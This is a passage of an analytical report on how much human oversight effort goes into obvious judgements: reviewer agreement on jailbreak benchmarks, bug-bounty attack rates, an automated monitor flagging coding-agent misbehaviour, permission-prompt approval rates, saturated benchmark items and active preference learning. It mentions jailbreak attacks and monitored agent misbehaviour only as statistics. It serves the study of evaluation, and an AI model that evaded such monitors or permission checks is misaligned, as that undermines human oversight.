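Recent reviewers have often agreed more than Anthropic's did in 2022, at least on the final verdict. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people independently reviewed 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it made the harmful act seem legitimate and 0.63 on whether it helped someone carry it out. They could agree that a response was unsafe but disagree about why, and the reasons matter for judging how serious it was. A single reviewer labelled the other 819 responses, so it is unknown which of those would have caused disagreement.

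Agreement also depends on how much the reviewer has to judge. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 on a fifth of a hand-labelled sample. They were experienced red-teamers but not specialists in biology, chemistry or the other fields involved. A response to a technical request counted as a success only if it was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess its accuracy. The annotators did not have to assess accuracy themselves, which removed the hardest part of the review. The automatic evaluators matched the human labels on 89% of the 600 labelled attempts.

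Easy cases can raise raw agreement without making reviewers any better at telling responses apart. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), annotators rating how harmful responses were agreed 65.7% of the time overall and 83.4% of the time on responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the Sonnet 4.5 responses, at 0.439 compared with 0.533 overall. This can happen when nearly every response gets the same rating, because annotators then agree often without having to distinguish much.

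Those annotators came from two groups, one working in US English and one in Mexican Spanish. Agreement was higher within each group (70.7% and 73.7%) than across the two combined, so some judgements that were obvious to one group were less obvious to the other. Language can also prevent a review. According to CSET, the DEF CON organisers began requiring reports in English because adjudicators had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

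### What system cards reveal

In the bug bounty for Claude Sonnet 5, attack success rates ranged from 0.19% to 14.29%, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lowest rate. A reviewer who assumed that every attack on Sonnet 5 had failed would have been right 99.8% of the time, so nearly all those reviews were obvious in the sense that their results were predictable. But that reviewer would have missed every successful attack, which the exercise was meant to find. The same assumption would have been right only about 65% of the time for Anthropic's red-team attempts in 2022.

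OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related kind of review, in which nobody is attacking the model. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks and had an automatic monitor rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at severity 3 or above and 13.62% at severity 1 or 2, leaving about 86% unflagged. A person would have to read 34 transcripts to check only the serious flags, or about 7,400 to check every flag. These figures measure how much the monitor filtered out, not how much a person would have found obvious.

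For the alignment assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. Those hundreds were sampled in several ways, so they can't show what share of the rest would have been easy to judge.

### The Llama 2 safety data

Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2 show that judging whether a response is safe and choosing between two responses can differ in difficulty. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%, so 44% of the individual responses were unsafe (the 35%, plus half of the 18%). That is so close to half that no one could have predicted the safety labels from the overall rate, whereas one could for Sonnet 5.

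If people prefer safe responses, as Meta believes, the safety labels determine which response is better in the 18%. But the labels may have been hard to assign, because a reviewer can easily miss a single dangerous instruction in a long, sensible answer.

In the other 82% of pairs, the safety labels don't determine the choice, but annotators may have assigned those labels in seconds. For example, two short refusals are plainly safe even if the annotator hesitates over which is more polite. The share of easy safety reviews could therefore be well above 18%, or below it if many of the mixed pairs needed close reading. The three percentages don't include the review times or repeated labels needed to tell which.

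### Permission requests from coding agents

Users of coding agents make a similar judgement when they decide whether a proposed action is safe. They are not paid reviewers, so this work falls outside the oversight budget, but its approval rate is unusually clear. Anthropic's coding agent asked permission by default for every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

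Anthropic thinks most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, which is plausible. But people can also approve requests without reading them, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users do push back on some kinds of request, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

In an Anthropic test, a vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. If ordinary users also refused 13.6% of dangerous requests and never refused a safe one, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all requests were dangerous (0.03 / 0.136). The approval rate alone is not enough to rule this out, but the true share is almost certainly far lower, partly because users also reject harmless actions that they don't want.

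The 97% also leaves out requests that never reached a user. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those commands were presumably the most routine, so counting them might raise the share of requests with obvious answers. The testers in the planted-command test had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real code.

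## How many evaluation items no longer separate models

An evaluation item is uninformative for a group of models if every model passes it or every model fails it. It adds the same amount to each score, so it can't help rank them. In item-level studies from 2026, such items make up between about a tenth and two-thirds of a test. The share of human time wasted on them is much smaller, because programs grade the answers in most of these tests.

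### Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. An AI agent writes a fix for each issue, and a program checks it by running the project's own tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared the published results of 134 systems issue by issue. The ten best systems all solved the same 285 issues and failed the same 51. Only the remaining 164 issues, or 33%, separated any of the ten.

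The share of issues that no longer separate models depends on which systems are compared. Among all 134 systems, the weakest of which solved only two issues, 94% of issues separated at least one system from another. The top two systems each solved 396 issues, 378 of them the same, so 36 issues separated them.

The 285 issues that all ten leading systems solve were mostly good test items. Over the period from 2023 to 2025, they separated strong systems from weak ones better than the 164 that still separate the top ten. Before any of these systems existed, annotators estimated that 49% of the 285 would take a person less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 that none of the ten solved. This suggests that many of the 51 are hard rather than broken. The newest systems in the data are from 2025, so the share of issues that all the leading systems solve is probably higher now.

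### Other tests

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave 12 models 406 expert-written questions on Indian financial regulation. All 12 answered the same 143 questions correctly and the same 5 incorrectly. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, 21 models all answered the same 31 of 380 questions correctly. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) describes a set of 3,000 questions on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling. The set's makers later removed 508 questions, including 477 that all six of their models had answered correctly. Apart from faulty questions and near-duplicates, they removed questions only from categories that exceeded a target size, so other questions that all six models answered correctly may remain.

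| Test | Items | Models compared | All passed | All failed | Uninformative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 67% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 299 | Top 10 | 73 | 65 | 46% |
| Indian financial regulation | 406 | 12 | 143 | 5 | 36.5% |
| Bazi | 3,000 | 6 | At least 477 | At least 1 | At least 16% |
| Bioengineering | 380 | 21 | 31 | Not given | At least 8% |

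These shares can't be used to rank the tests, because they also depend on which models were tested. An item is informative if even one model's result differs from the others, so a panel of 21 models will tend to leave fewer unanimous items than a panel of six, as will a panel that mixes weak and strong models compared with one whose models are similar in strength.

The definition also treats all the remaining items as equally useful, but some separate more pairs of models than others. If k of 12 models answer an item correctly, it separates k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs. An item that 11 models answer correctly separates 11 pairs, while one that six answer correctly separates 36. Pall found that the questions answered correctly by four to nine models made up a third of the test (134 questions) but supplied 69% of all the separated pairs.

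In a larger study, *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models eight times each on 23,250 items from 18 tests of image understanding. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. Some of those items can still separate a weak model from the rest, so the share that separates no models is probably smaller. All 12 models failed another 695 items. People who checked these found that 27.8% had a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a faulty grading rule.

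Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for items on which accuracy didn't rise from weaker to stronger models. With six Qwen3 models of different sizes, they found no rise on 61.93% of the items in PopQA, a trivia test. That share includes items on which the weaker models did better. The results of such tests can also depend on the models chosen. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged items on which stronger models did suspiciously worse. These made up 3.79% of the set with one family of models and 28.13% with a mixture of families.

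Whole benchmarks can stop separating the best models too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the top and fifth-ranked models divided by the gap's standard error. A benchmark counted as highly saturated if the index was at least 0.7, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

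The count of 29 depends heavily on how the error was estimated. The estimate used the square root of the number of items to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so a test with 500 items counted as if it had about 22. This makes the errors larger and the models harder to tell apart. When the full number of items was used, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order changed little. Using the full number would almost certainly lower the count.

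Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, in which the top models are tied near the highest achievable score, from stagnation, in which they are tied but could still improve. Their index measures only how close the top scores are, so it can't be used to distinguish them. They also point out that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task.

Developers have stopped reporting scores on some older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on the general-knowledge test MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. It cautions that developers may have had reasons other than saturation for omitting them.

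### What happens to rankings when the items are removed

Removing items that every model passed or every model failed cannot change a ranking. The best system on SWE-bench Verified solved 396 of 500 issues and the eighth-best solved 382, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. Removing such issues leaves 164, of which the two systems solved 111 and 97, and the gap grows to 8.5 points. The difference is still 14 issues, so the evidence that one system is better is no stronger.

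McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for such comparisons, uses only the items that one model passed and the other failed. Liu and colleagues applied it to the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 systems and found no significant differences. The typical pair disagreed on 61 issues, but their total scores differed by only one. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 issues and a much wider range of systems, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

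Looser rules for removing items can change model rankings, but in the largest trial the rankings changed little. Yuan and colleagues cut their 23,250 items to 7,262 and compared how 27 models ranked before and after. The rank correlation was 0.98, the top three stayed the same, and 21 models moved by at most one place. The largest fall was four places, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 4,954 of the 15,988 removed items were easy ones. Most of the others were items that models could often answer without seeing the image, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of removing easy items alone.

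Keeping only the items that separate models best can make the top-ranked model depend more on how the test is set up. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable set-ups, which varied the order of the options, the prompt wording and the way answers were read. Models' answers to the items that separated them best were more likely to change from right to wrong when the set-up changed. Four different models came first under at least one set-up on the full test, compared with an average of 5.1 on random subsets of 100 items and 5.7 on the 100 most discriminating items. Most of the increase therefore came from using fewer items, and the rest from choosing the most discriminating ones.

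### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench tests reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better response higher. In 2025, Wang and colleagues were choosing tests for the reward models they had trained on HelpSteer3, and they judged RewardBench no longer relevant for comparing the best models because the top ones were passing more than 95% of it. Even an ordinary GPT-4o judge passed more than 97% of items in RewardBench's coding sections, which left at most five of 164 to improve on in each section, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

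When five models each pass 95% of items, the number of items that separate them depends on whether they fail the same ones. No item separates them if they all fail the same 5%, but if each fails a different 5%, a quarter of the items separate one model from the other four.

Some RewardBench items were also easy because the correct and wrong responses were formatted differently. In the mathematics section, the correct responses put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could pass by recognising the format without checking the mathematics.

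RM-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used instead, is now saturating too. The best score they found in earlier work was 70.1%, and their own models raised it to 82.4%. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists scores as high as 92.8%. The harder items still separate models well. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces figures in which two Skywork reward models scored 88.9% and 91.9% on the easy items, a gap of 3 points, but 42.1% and 70.1% on the hard ones, a gap of 28 points.

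Models have more room to improve on RewardBench 2. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, with a best score of 84.1%. The best score in the *Skill-RM* comparison a year later was 85.0%. Part of the drop from the original comes from the format, because on most items the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four instead of two. If its errors were independent, a model that ranked the correct response above any one wrong response 95% of the time would rank it above all three only 86% of the time (0.95³).

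The average also hides large differences between sections. The top model in Malik and colleagues' results passed 98.4% of the items on staying on topic and 96.7% of those on safety, but only 66.3% of those on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The newer *OSReward* (2026) tests whether models can judge how well an AI agent has used a computer, and the best model was 89.7% accurate.

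### Draws between models

When people compare two models' responses, a prompt on which the models draw is the nearest equivalent of an uninformative item. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena and two related sites, where 30% to 40% of comparisons ended in draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

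The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good. Suppose a strong model is expected to beat a weak one three times in four. A user asks both for the capital of Australia, both say Canberra, and the user calls it a draw. The system counts this as half a win for the strong model, which is less than the expected three-quarters, so it lowers that model's rating and raises the other's. But any competent model would have answered correctly, so the draw doesn't show which would do better on a hard question. Repeated draws on problems that most other models fail are much better evidence that two models are close in ability.

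Tang and colleagues found that the closeness of two models' ratings hardly predicted draws. Draws were slightly less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating gaps. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, the four rating systems they tried predicted later results better, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random brought no such gain.

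These effects are real but modest. If 35% of other comparisons ended in draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean that about 48% of comparisons on the easiest prompts did. Users would still have picked a winner in about half of the comparisons on easy prompts, so an easy question doesn't always make the comparison obvious. They may have preferred one response's style or length.

### Choosing prompts to avoid ties

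In 2023, researchers tried to save annotators' time by predicting which prompts would produce ties. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, had two models respond to each prompt and recorded the probability that each model gave to every word fragment it wrote. They measured how much the two sets of probabilities differed, using Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p_A log(p_A / p_B)

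p_A and p_B are the probabilities at the same position in the two responses, rescaled so that each set sums to 1. Annotators then judged the prompts with the largest differences first. The top fifth of the ranking had up to 54% fewer ties than a random sample.

The method moves annotation effort away from near-ties, but it can move it towards obvious comparisons as well as difficult ones. One of the paper's examples of a useful prompt asks for a sentence containing "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One model writes that a man sits at a table in a kitchen, and the other writes that the kitchen sits at the table. The first sentence is obviously better, so no annotator is needed to choose between them. A large difference in length, however, can produce a contested comparison.

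The models in the study were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and such plain failures are rarer in current models. For routine comparisons, developers can now use an LLM judge on a fixed set of hard prompts, without annotators. In Arena-Hard, a widely used example, the judge compares two models' responses to each of 500 prompts, once in each order. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) instead adapts the test to the model, selecting items whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability because those are the most informative.

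Automatic judging makes it less expensive to compare nearly tied responses, but it doesn't make the verdicts reliable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the same Arena-Hard comparison three times with the same responses and instructions. The overall score moved by only about one point, but an average of 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between runs. The share was 43.4% among prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties in a separate run, and about 5% among those where it had shown the strongest preferences.

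### Where the human time goes

People spend time writing and checking each evaluation item, and sometimes grading models' answers to it. If writing and checking an item takes w minutes, grading an answer takes g minutes and developers run the test R times, the item takes w + Rg minutes of human time in total. With automatic grading, g is zero, so reusing the item takes no more human time.

If each of the 148 uninformative questions on Indian financial regulation took 30 minutes to write and check, together they took 74 hours of expert time. If people also spent two minutes grading each answer, testing 100 models would add another 493 hours. Grading the answers with a program would add no human time. The large savings are therefore in tests that people have to grade again for every model, such as Meta's safety test for Llama 2.

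Automatically graded easy items use computing time. Yuan and colleagues needed 775 hours of GPU time to run one model on their 18 benchmarks. That is a reason to shorten a test, but computing time doesn't count as human oversight.

Writers could save some of the initial expert time if they knew which questions every model would answer correctly, but this is hard to judge in advance. Pall's questions were labelled easy, medium or hard based on the number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models. He concludes that effort spent on questions every competent model can answer yields "descriptive completeness rather than measurement power". Many items in older tests were informative when written and became uninformative only as models improved.

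Checking items can take a large share of the effort of building a benchmark. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from about 3,000 prompts, keeping 1,865 after further filtering and manual checks. They verified every mathematics item by hand because software often misreads the final answer in a long solution.

Models' test results can show which items are worth checking further. Of the 695 items that all 12 image models failed, about 193 were faulty, or more than one in four. *BioEVAL* asked experts to check the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 of the 31 that every model answered correctly. Checking failed items seems the better use of scarce expert time, though a question that every model passes can still have a wrong answer key if all the models make the same mistake.

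### Easy items as regression tests

An item that all current models pass can still expose a fault in a later model. Software engineers rerun old checks after every change to make sure nothing has broken, a practice called regression testing. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a coding agent, deliberately included SWE-bench tasks that the agents consistently solved. If a change to the software made an agent fail one of them, the researchers would see it.

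Items that all the leading systems solve can still separate them from lower-ranked ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten systems all solved the same 285 issues, but the top 50 all solved only 146 of them. At least one of the next 40 systems therefore failed each of the other 139, nearly half of the 285. Deleting the 285 issues would have removed a useful check on whether a new system matched the leaders.

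Suppose a system that works properly has a 99% chance of passing each of the 285 issues. It would fail about three on average. If a new version failed 20, its developers would have good reason to look for a fault, even if gains on harder issues had raised its total score.

A model can fail an easy item because the test set-up changed, even if the model has not got worse. In Parupudi's experiment, an average of 85% of models' correct answers under the standard set-up became wrong under at least one other set-up. Developers therefore need to keep the set-up fixed between model versions, or they may mistake a change in the prompt format for a change in the model.

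Tests that rely on an LLM judge can fail even when nothing has changed. In Yorke's experiment, about one outcome in 20 changed this way, even where the judge had shown a strong preference. A set of 100 such prompts would produce about five false alarms per run. Developers can repeat the failed comparisons automatically and ask a person to look only at those that keep failing.

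## What an obvious label is worth, per label and per minute

An evenly matched comparison is worth about 25 times as much as one whose winner was 99% predictable when the goal is to measure how much better one response is than another. Annotators would have to judge obvious comparisons 25 times as fast to make up the difference, and the few studies that have timed annotators suggest that they judge obvious comparisons only slightly faster. If the goal is instead to learn how much people care about one quality, such as accuracy, the best comparison is one whose winner is already about 92% predictable.

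### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how useful an observation is for estimating an unknown quantity. It depends on how sharply the probability of an outcome changes when that quantity changes. Suppose the unknown is the gap between two scores. If the favourite would win almost every time whether the gap were 5 or 6, a win does little to distinguish 5 from 6. Information from independent labels adds up, and the total limits how precise an estimate can be. The variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than 1 divided by that total, according to *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides.

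In the Bradley–Terry model, let d = r_A − r_B be the gap and p = σ(d) the chance that A wins. If A wins, the log-probability of the label is log p, and its slope with respect to d is 1 − p. If B wins, the log-probability is log(1 − p), with slope −p. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, weighting each outcome by its probability:

I(d) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If one option in a pair is preferred with probability p, each label provides p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the log-odds gap between the two options. That is 0.25 for an even comparison (p = 0.5) and 0.0099 for one at p = 0.99. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes 25 units in total, which is 100 labels for an even pair and about 2,500 for a pair at 99%.

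Almost all the information in obvious comparisons comes from upsets. At p = 0.99, the expected result contributes about 0.0001 to the sum and the upset contributes 0.0098, so the 1% of labels that go against the favourite supply 99% of the information. This is why a weak model's rare wins can have so much influence on a leaderboard.

The same formula applies to test items. The Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and sets the chance p of a correct answer at σ(ability − difficulty). An item then carries p(1 − p) of information about ability. About 25 items that a model passes 99% of the time provide as much information as one that it passes half the time. Items that it fails 99% of the time are just as uninformative. The formula covers only the measurement of ability, so it leaves out an easy item's value as a regression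 test.

The Stanford slides suggest that choosing comparisons well can save 80% of annotation costs. Replacing obvious comparisons with even ones, where either answer is equally likely, would rarely save that much by itself. Suppose that 32% of comparisons are 95% predictable, the upper limit for Llama 2's safety data, and the rest are even. The obvious ones then supply only 8% of the information, but a set of only even comparisons would still need 74% as many labels to supply the same total. To save 80% this way, the average comparison would have to start out about 95% predictable. Larger savings have to come from other changes, such as avoiding comparisons that repeat what earlier ones established.

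### Ten seconds against five minutes

Skywork's quickest pairs took ten seconds to judge and its slowest took five minutes. If the quickest were 99% predictable and the slowest were 50/50, the quickest yielded slightly more information per second, measured as p(1 − p) divided by time (0.0099 / 10 = 0.00099, against 0.25 / 300 = 0.00083).

This pairing of times with difficulty is an assumption, because Skywork didn't report them together. Its annotators could use search engines and language models, so some of the longest judgements may have been fact checks that ended in a clear answer. The estimated cost per pair varied much less than the time, from $0.10 to $0.70. If the cheapest pairs were obvious and the most expensive were even, the even ones yielded 3.6 times as much information per dollar.

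The advantage of the ten-second pairs also disappears if annotators sometimes click carelessly. If 2% of labels are random, an even comparison loses only 4% of its information, but one at 99% loses about half, falling from 0.0099 to 0.0049, because half of its upsets are now accidents that can't be distinguished from real ones. The ten-second pair then yields 0.00049 per second, against 0.00080 for the five-minute pair. A rate of 2% is plausible. In their mouse-tracking experiment, de Langis and colleagues discarded 1.9% of trials because the participant had read less than a tenth of the words, perhaps after moving on by accident.

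### What annotators' times show

The typical time per judgement varies widely between studies. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that 21 people averaged 56 seconds per judgement on a harmlessness dataset and 57 seconds on a helpfulness dataset, after removing long pauses. The medians were 48 and 47 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing the better response took 419 seconds, because the researchers had picked challenging queries and the responses were long. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose only to 455 seconds. Annotators apparently spent most of their time reading and thinking about the responses, so further questions about the same pair added little time.

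*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether obvious pairs are quicker to judge, using the times recorded in MultiPref. Within a typical annotator's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with how strongly the four annotators agreed. Across all annotators, the correlation with agreement was −0.05. If obvious pairs take as long as evenly matched ones, the 25-fold difference per label also holds per minute.

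Some of the effect may be hidden in MultiPref's times, because they include time spent on other work, such as rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and giving reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues think a simpler task, with a forced choice and immediate feedback, might show a stronger link between speed and preference.

Reading behaviour suggests why the time savings are small. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, participants skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. They probably recognised some poor responses early and stopped reading, but skipping six more words, at about a third of a second each, saves only two seconds. Participants also re-read a section in 54% of trials. Of those who did, 74% returned to their chosen response last, apparently to check it before submitting. Re-reading was no more common when the two responses were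 similar in meaning, even though similar responses might need more checking.

### A model of decision time

Psychologists have a model that predicts both choices and decision times, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies to learning from preferences. A person first spends a fixed time taking in the options. Evidence then accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option, and the person chooses it. The larger the difference in quality, the faster the evidence builds up. The resulting choice probabilities are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The average decision time T, relative to that for an even pair, works out as:

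T(d) / T(0) = (2/d) tanh(d/2)

At p = 0.99, d is about 4.6 and the ratio is 0.43, so the model predicts that people decide obvious comparisons a little more than twice as fast as even ones. Counting only decision time, an even comparison still yields about 11 times as much information per minute. Including reading time brings the advantage closer to 25. If each pair takes 40 seconds to read and the even one takes another 20 seconds to decide, the even one yields about 20 times as much information per minute.

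Decision times could also make obvious labels more useful. Even among choices that are at least 99% predictable, a faster decision suggests a stronger preference. The large-sample formulas in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* imply that recording decision times would make each comparison at least ten times as informative if every comparison in the set were 99% predictable. This requires the time spent taking in the options to be constant, which may be reasonable for a choice between two snacks, but not for responses of very different lengths.

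Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, using the time annotators took as a sign of preference strength. They compared each annotator's times only with that same annotator's times on texts of similar length. The models scored 72.4% on held-out MultiPref comparisons and 47.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.2% and 47.7% when random numbers replaced the times. The times added almost nothing, at least as MultiPref recorded them.

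### Why an even comparison isn't always best

So far the unknown has been the gap between two particular responses. A reward model also has to learn what makes responses better in general so that it can score new ones.

Suppose only factual errors matter, and each error lowers the score by w. If one response has x more errors than the other, the gap between their scores is d = wx. A small change in w changes d by x times as much, so the slope is x times as steep and the information about w is x²p(1 − p).

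If both responses have the same number of errors, x is zero, so the choice is a coin flip and carries no information about how much errors matter. A bigger difference in errors makes the choice more sensitive to w, but it also makes the winner more predictable. Since x = d/w, the information is proportional to d²p(1 − p), which peaks where d tanh(d/2) = 2. This happens at a gap of about 2.4, where the favored response is chosen about 92% of the time.

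| Chance that the favourite wins | Score gap | Information about the gap, as a share of the maximum | Information about the weight of a feature, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 96% | 9% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 52% |
| 92% | 2.40 | 31% | 100% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19% | 94% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.4% | 11% |

For learning the weight of a feature, a comparison at 99% is about five times as informative as one at 60%, but only if that feature is what separates the two responses. An obvious comparison between a correct answer and gibberish may have little to do with how much people mind one factual error. Careless clicks also make the most lopsided comparisons less informative, which shifts the peak in informativeness slightly towards closer ones.

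### Active Reward Modeling and moderate gaps

Real reward models depend on many features. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) studied how to select comparisons for such models, a task they call active reward modeling. Their features were the numbers a reward model computes just before its final score. The information from a comparison is then a matrix, equal to the difference between the two responses' features times its own transpose, multiplied by p(1 − p). Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, picks the batch of comparisons for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant, which in effect shrinks the uncertainty about all the weights together.

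A batch scores well under this rule if its pairs differ in many ways and few of them are lopsided. Shen and colleagues therefore favour pairs with moderate gaps. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

The value of a comparison also depends on what the model has already learned. In the Stanford slides, the gain from adding one comparison under the D-optimal rule is log(1 + p(1 − p)v), where p is the model's predicted probability that one option wins and v is the variance of its estimate of the gap between the two. Suppose the model gives one pair even odds and has been trained on many similar pairs, so v is 0.1. In a second pair, it gives one option a 99% chance of winning, but it has been trained on few similar pairs, so v is 4. The gains are 0.025 and 0.039, so the apparently obvious comparison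 is worth more. After the model has been trained on enough pairs of the second kind, v falls, and so does the value of adding another.

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with three language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, formed 22,500 pairs from the responses, and had each rule choose 125 to 1,000 of them to label. The D-optimal rule and a variant that accounts for earlier labels gave the best and most stable results, beating the rules that chose pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% or pairs with the largest predicted gaps.

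In this experiment, a public reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Fatigue and disagreement between labellers therefore played no part, and every label took the same time. The results support choosing moderate gaps when value is measured per label, but they don't show whether the advantage would be the same per minute.

### The argument for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design has the wrong goal. In their view, a reward model should predict the winner of every pair correctly, which requires knowing the sign of each gap but not its exact size. If the confidence interval for a gap runs from 1 to 5, it is wide but the winner is clear. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower but leaves the winner in doubt, so more labels should go to that pair.

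Their simplest rule takes the margin of error for each gap, subtracts the absolute size of the estimated gap, and selects the pair with the largest result. The first pair has a margin of error of 2 and an estimated gap of 3, giving −1. The second has a margin of error of 0.6 and an estimated gap of 0.1, giving 0.5.

They prove that the savings can be large in a simple case. Suppose there are n unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A rule that looks only at the uncertainty of each estimate spreads the labels almost evenly and needs roughly n/ε² labels. Their rule needs roughly n + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200.

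By the same formula, identifying the better response when the gap is 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels, although people would choose that response only 50.25% of the time. The weakness of this goal is that it can put the most effort into the decisions that matter least. Zhao and Jun avoid the extreme case by assuming that no gap is exactly zero. If one were, its interval would keep shrinking around zero without ever identifying a winner.

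Both approaches assume that all annotators share the same underlying scores and that disagreement is random variation around them. This assumption fails for contested comparisons. If half of the annotators want detail and half want brevity, the fitted gap may be close to zero, and the near-tie rule will keep selecting the comparison for more labels even though they won't reveal a right answer.

Repeated judgements give some idea of how noisy close choices are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A person with an 80% chance of choosing one response would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so this inconsistency is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model. But choices rated "slightly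 better" were inconsistent enough that the study tested models only on those rated "much better". A noisy label can still help to estimate a gap when averaged with many others, but it is much less useful as the answer key for a test item.

In experiments on Anthropic's data, Zhao and Jun found that their rule predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early on but improved little after that, while choosing the pairs closest to 50% started slowly and nearly caught up. This suggests that varied comparisons matter most when the model has been trained on few labels, and close ones matter more later. When the trained models were used to pick the best of eight responses, their rule's gains over D-optimal design were smaller than its gains over some other rules, and some confidence intervals included zero.

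### When the model is unsure but a person can tell

A reward model may put a pair of responses at 50% because they are equally good, or because it can't detect which one contains an error. Labels are worth far more in the second case. The Stanford slides separate the two cases by taking the current uncertainty about the label and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the true scores were known.

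Suppose that one of two answers to a mathematics question contains a serious error, and the model assigns each answer a 50% chance of being the wrong one. The label then has one bit of uncertainty. If an expert picks the correct answer 99% of the time, only 0.08 bits would remain if the scores were known, so the label supplies 0.92 bits. A label supplies nothing if the model already has the exact gap between the scores. This is true of an exact tie, where the outcome is just as uncertain with the scores known, and of an obvious pair, however quickly someone labels it.

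The quality of the judgement matters as much as the choice of pair. An annotator who spots the error half the time and otherwise guesses is right 75% of the time. Each of that annotator's labels supplies only 0.19 bits, about a fifth as much as the expert's. A careful check of the mathematics therefore yields more information per minute, even if it takes four times as long.

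## Whether obvious pairs help or waste training

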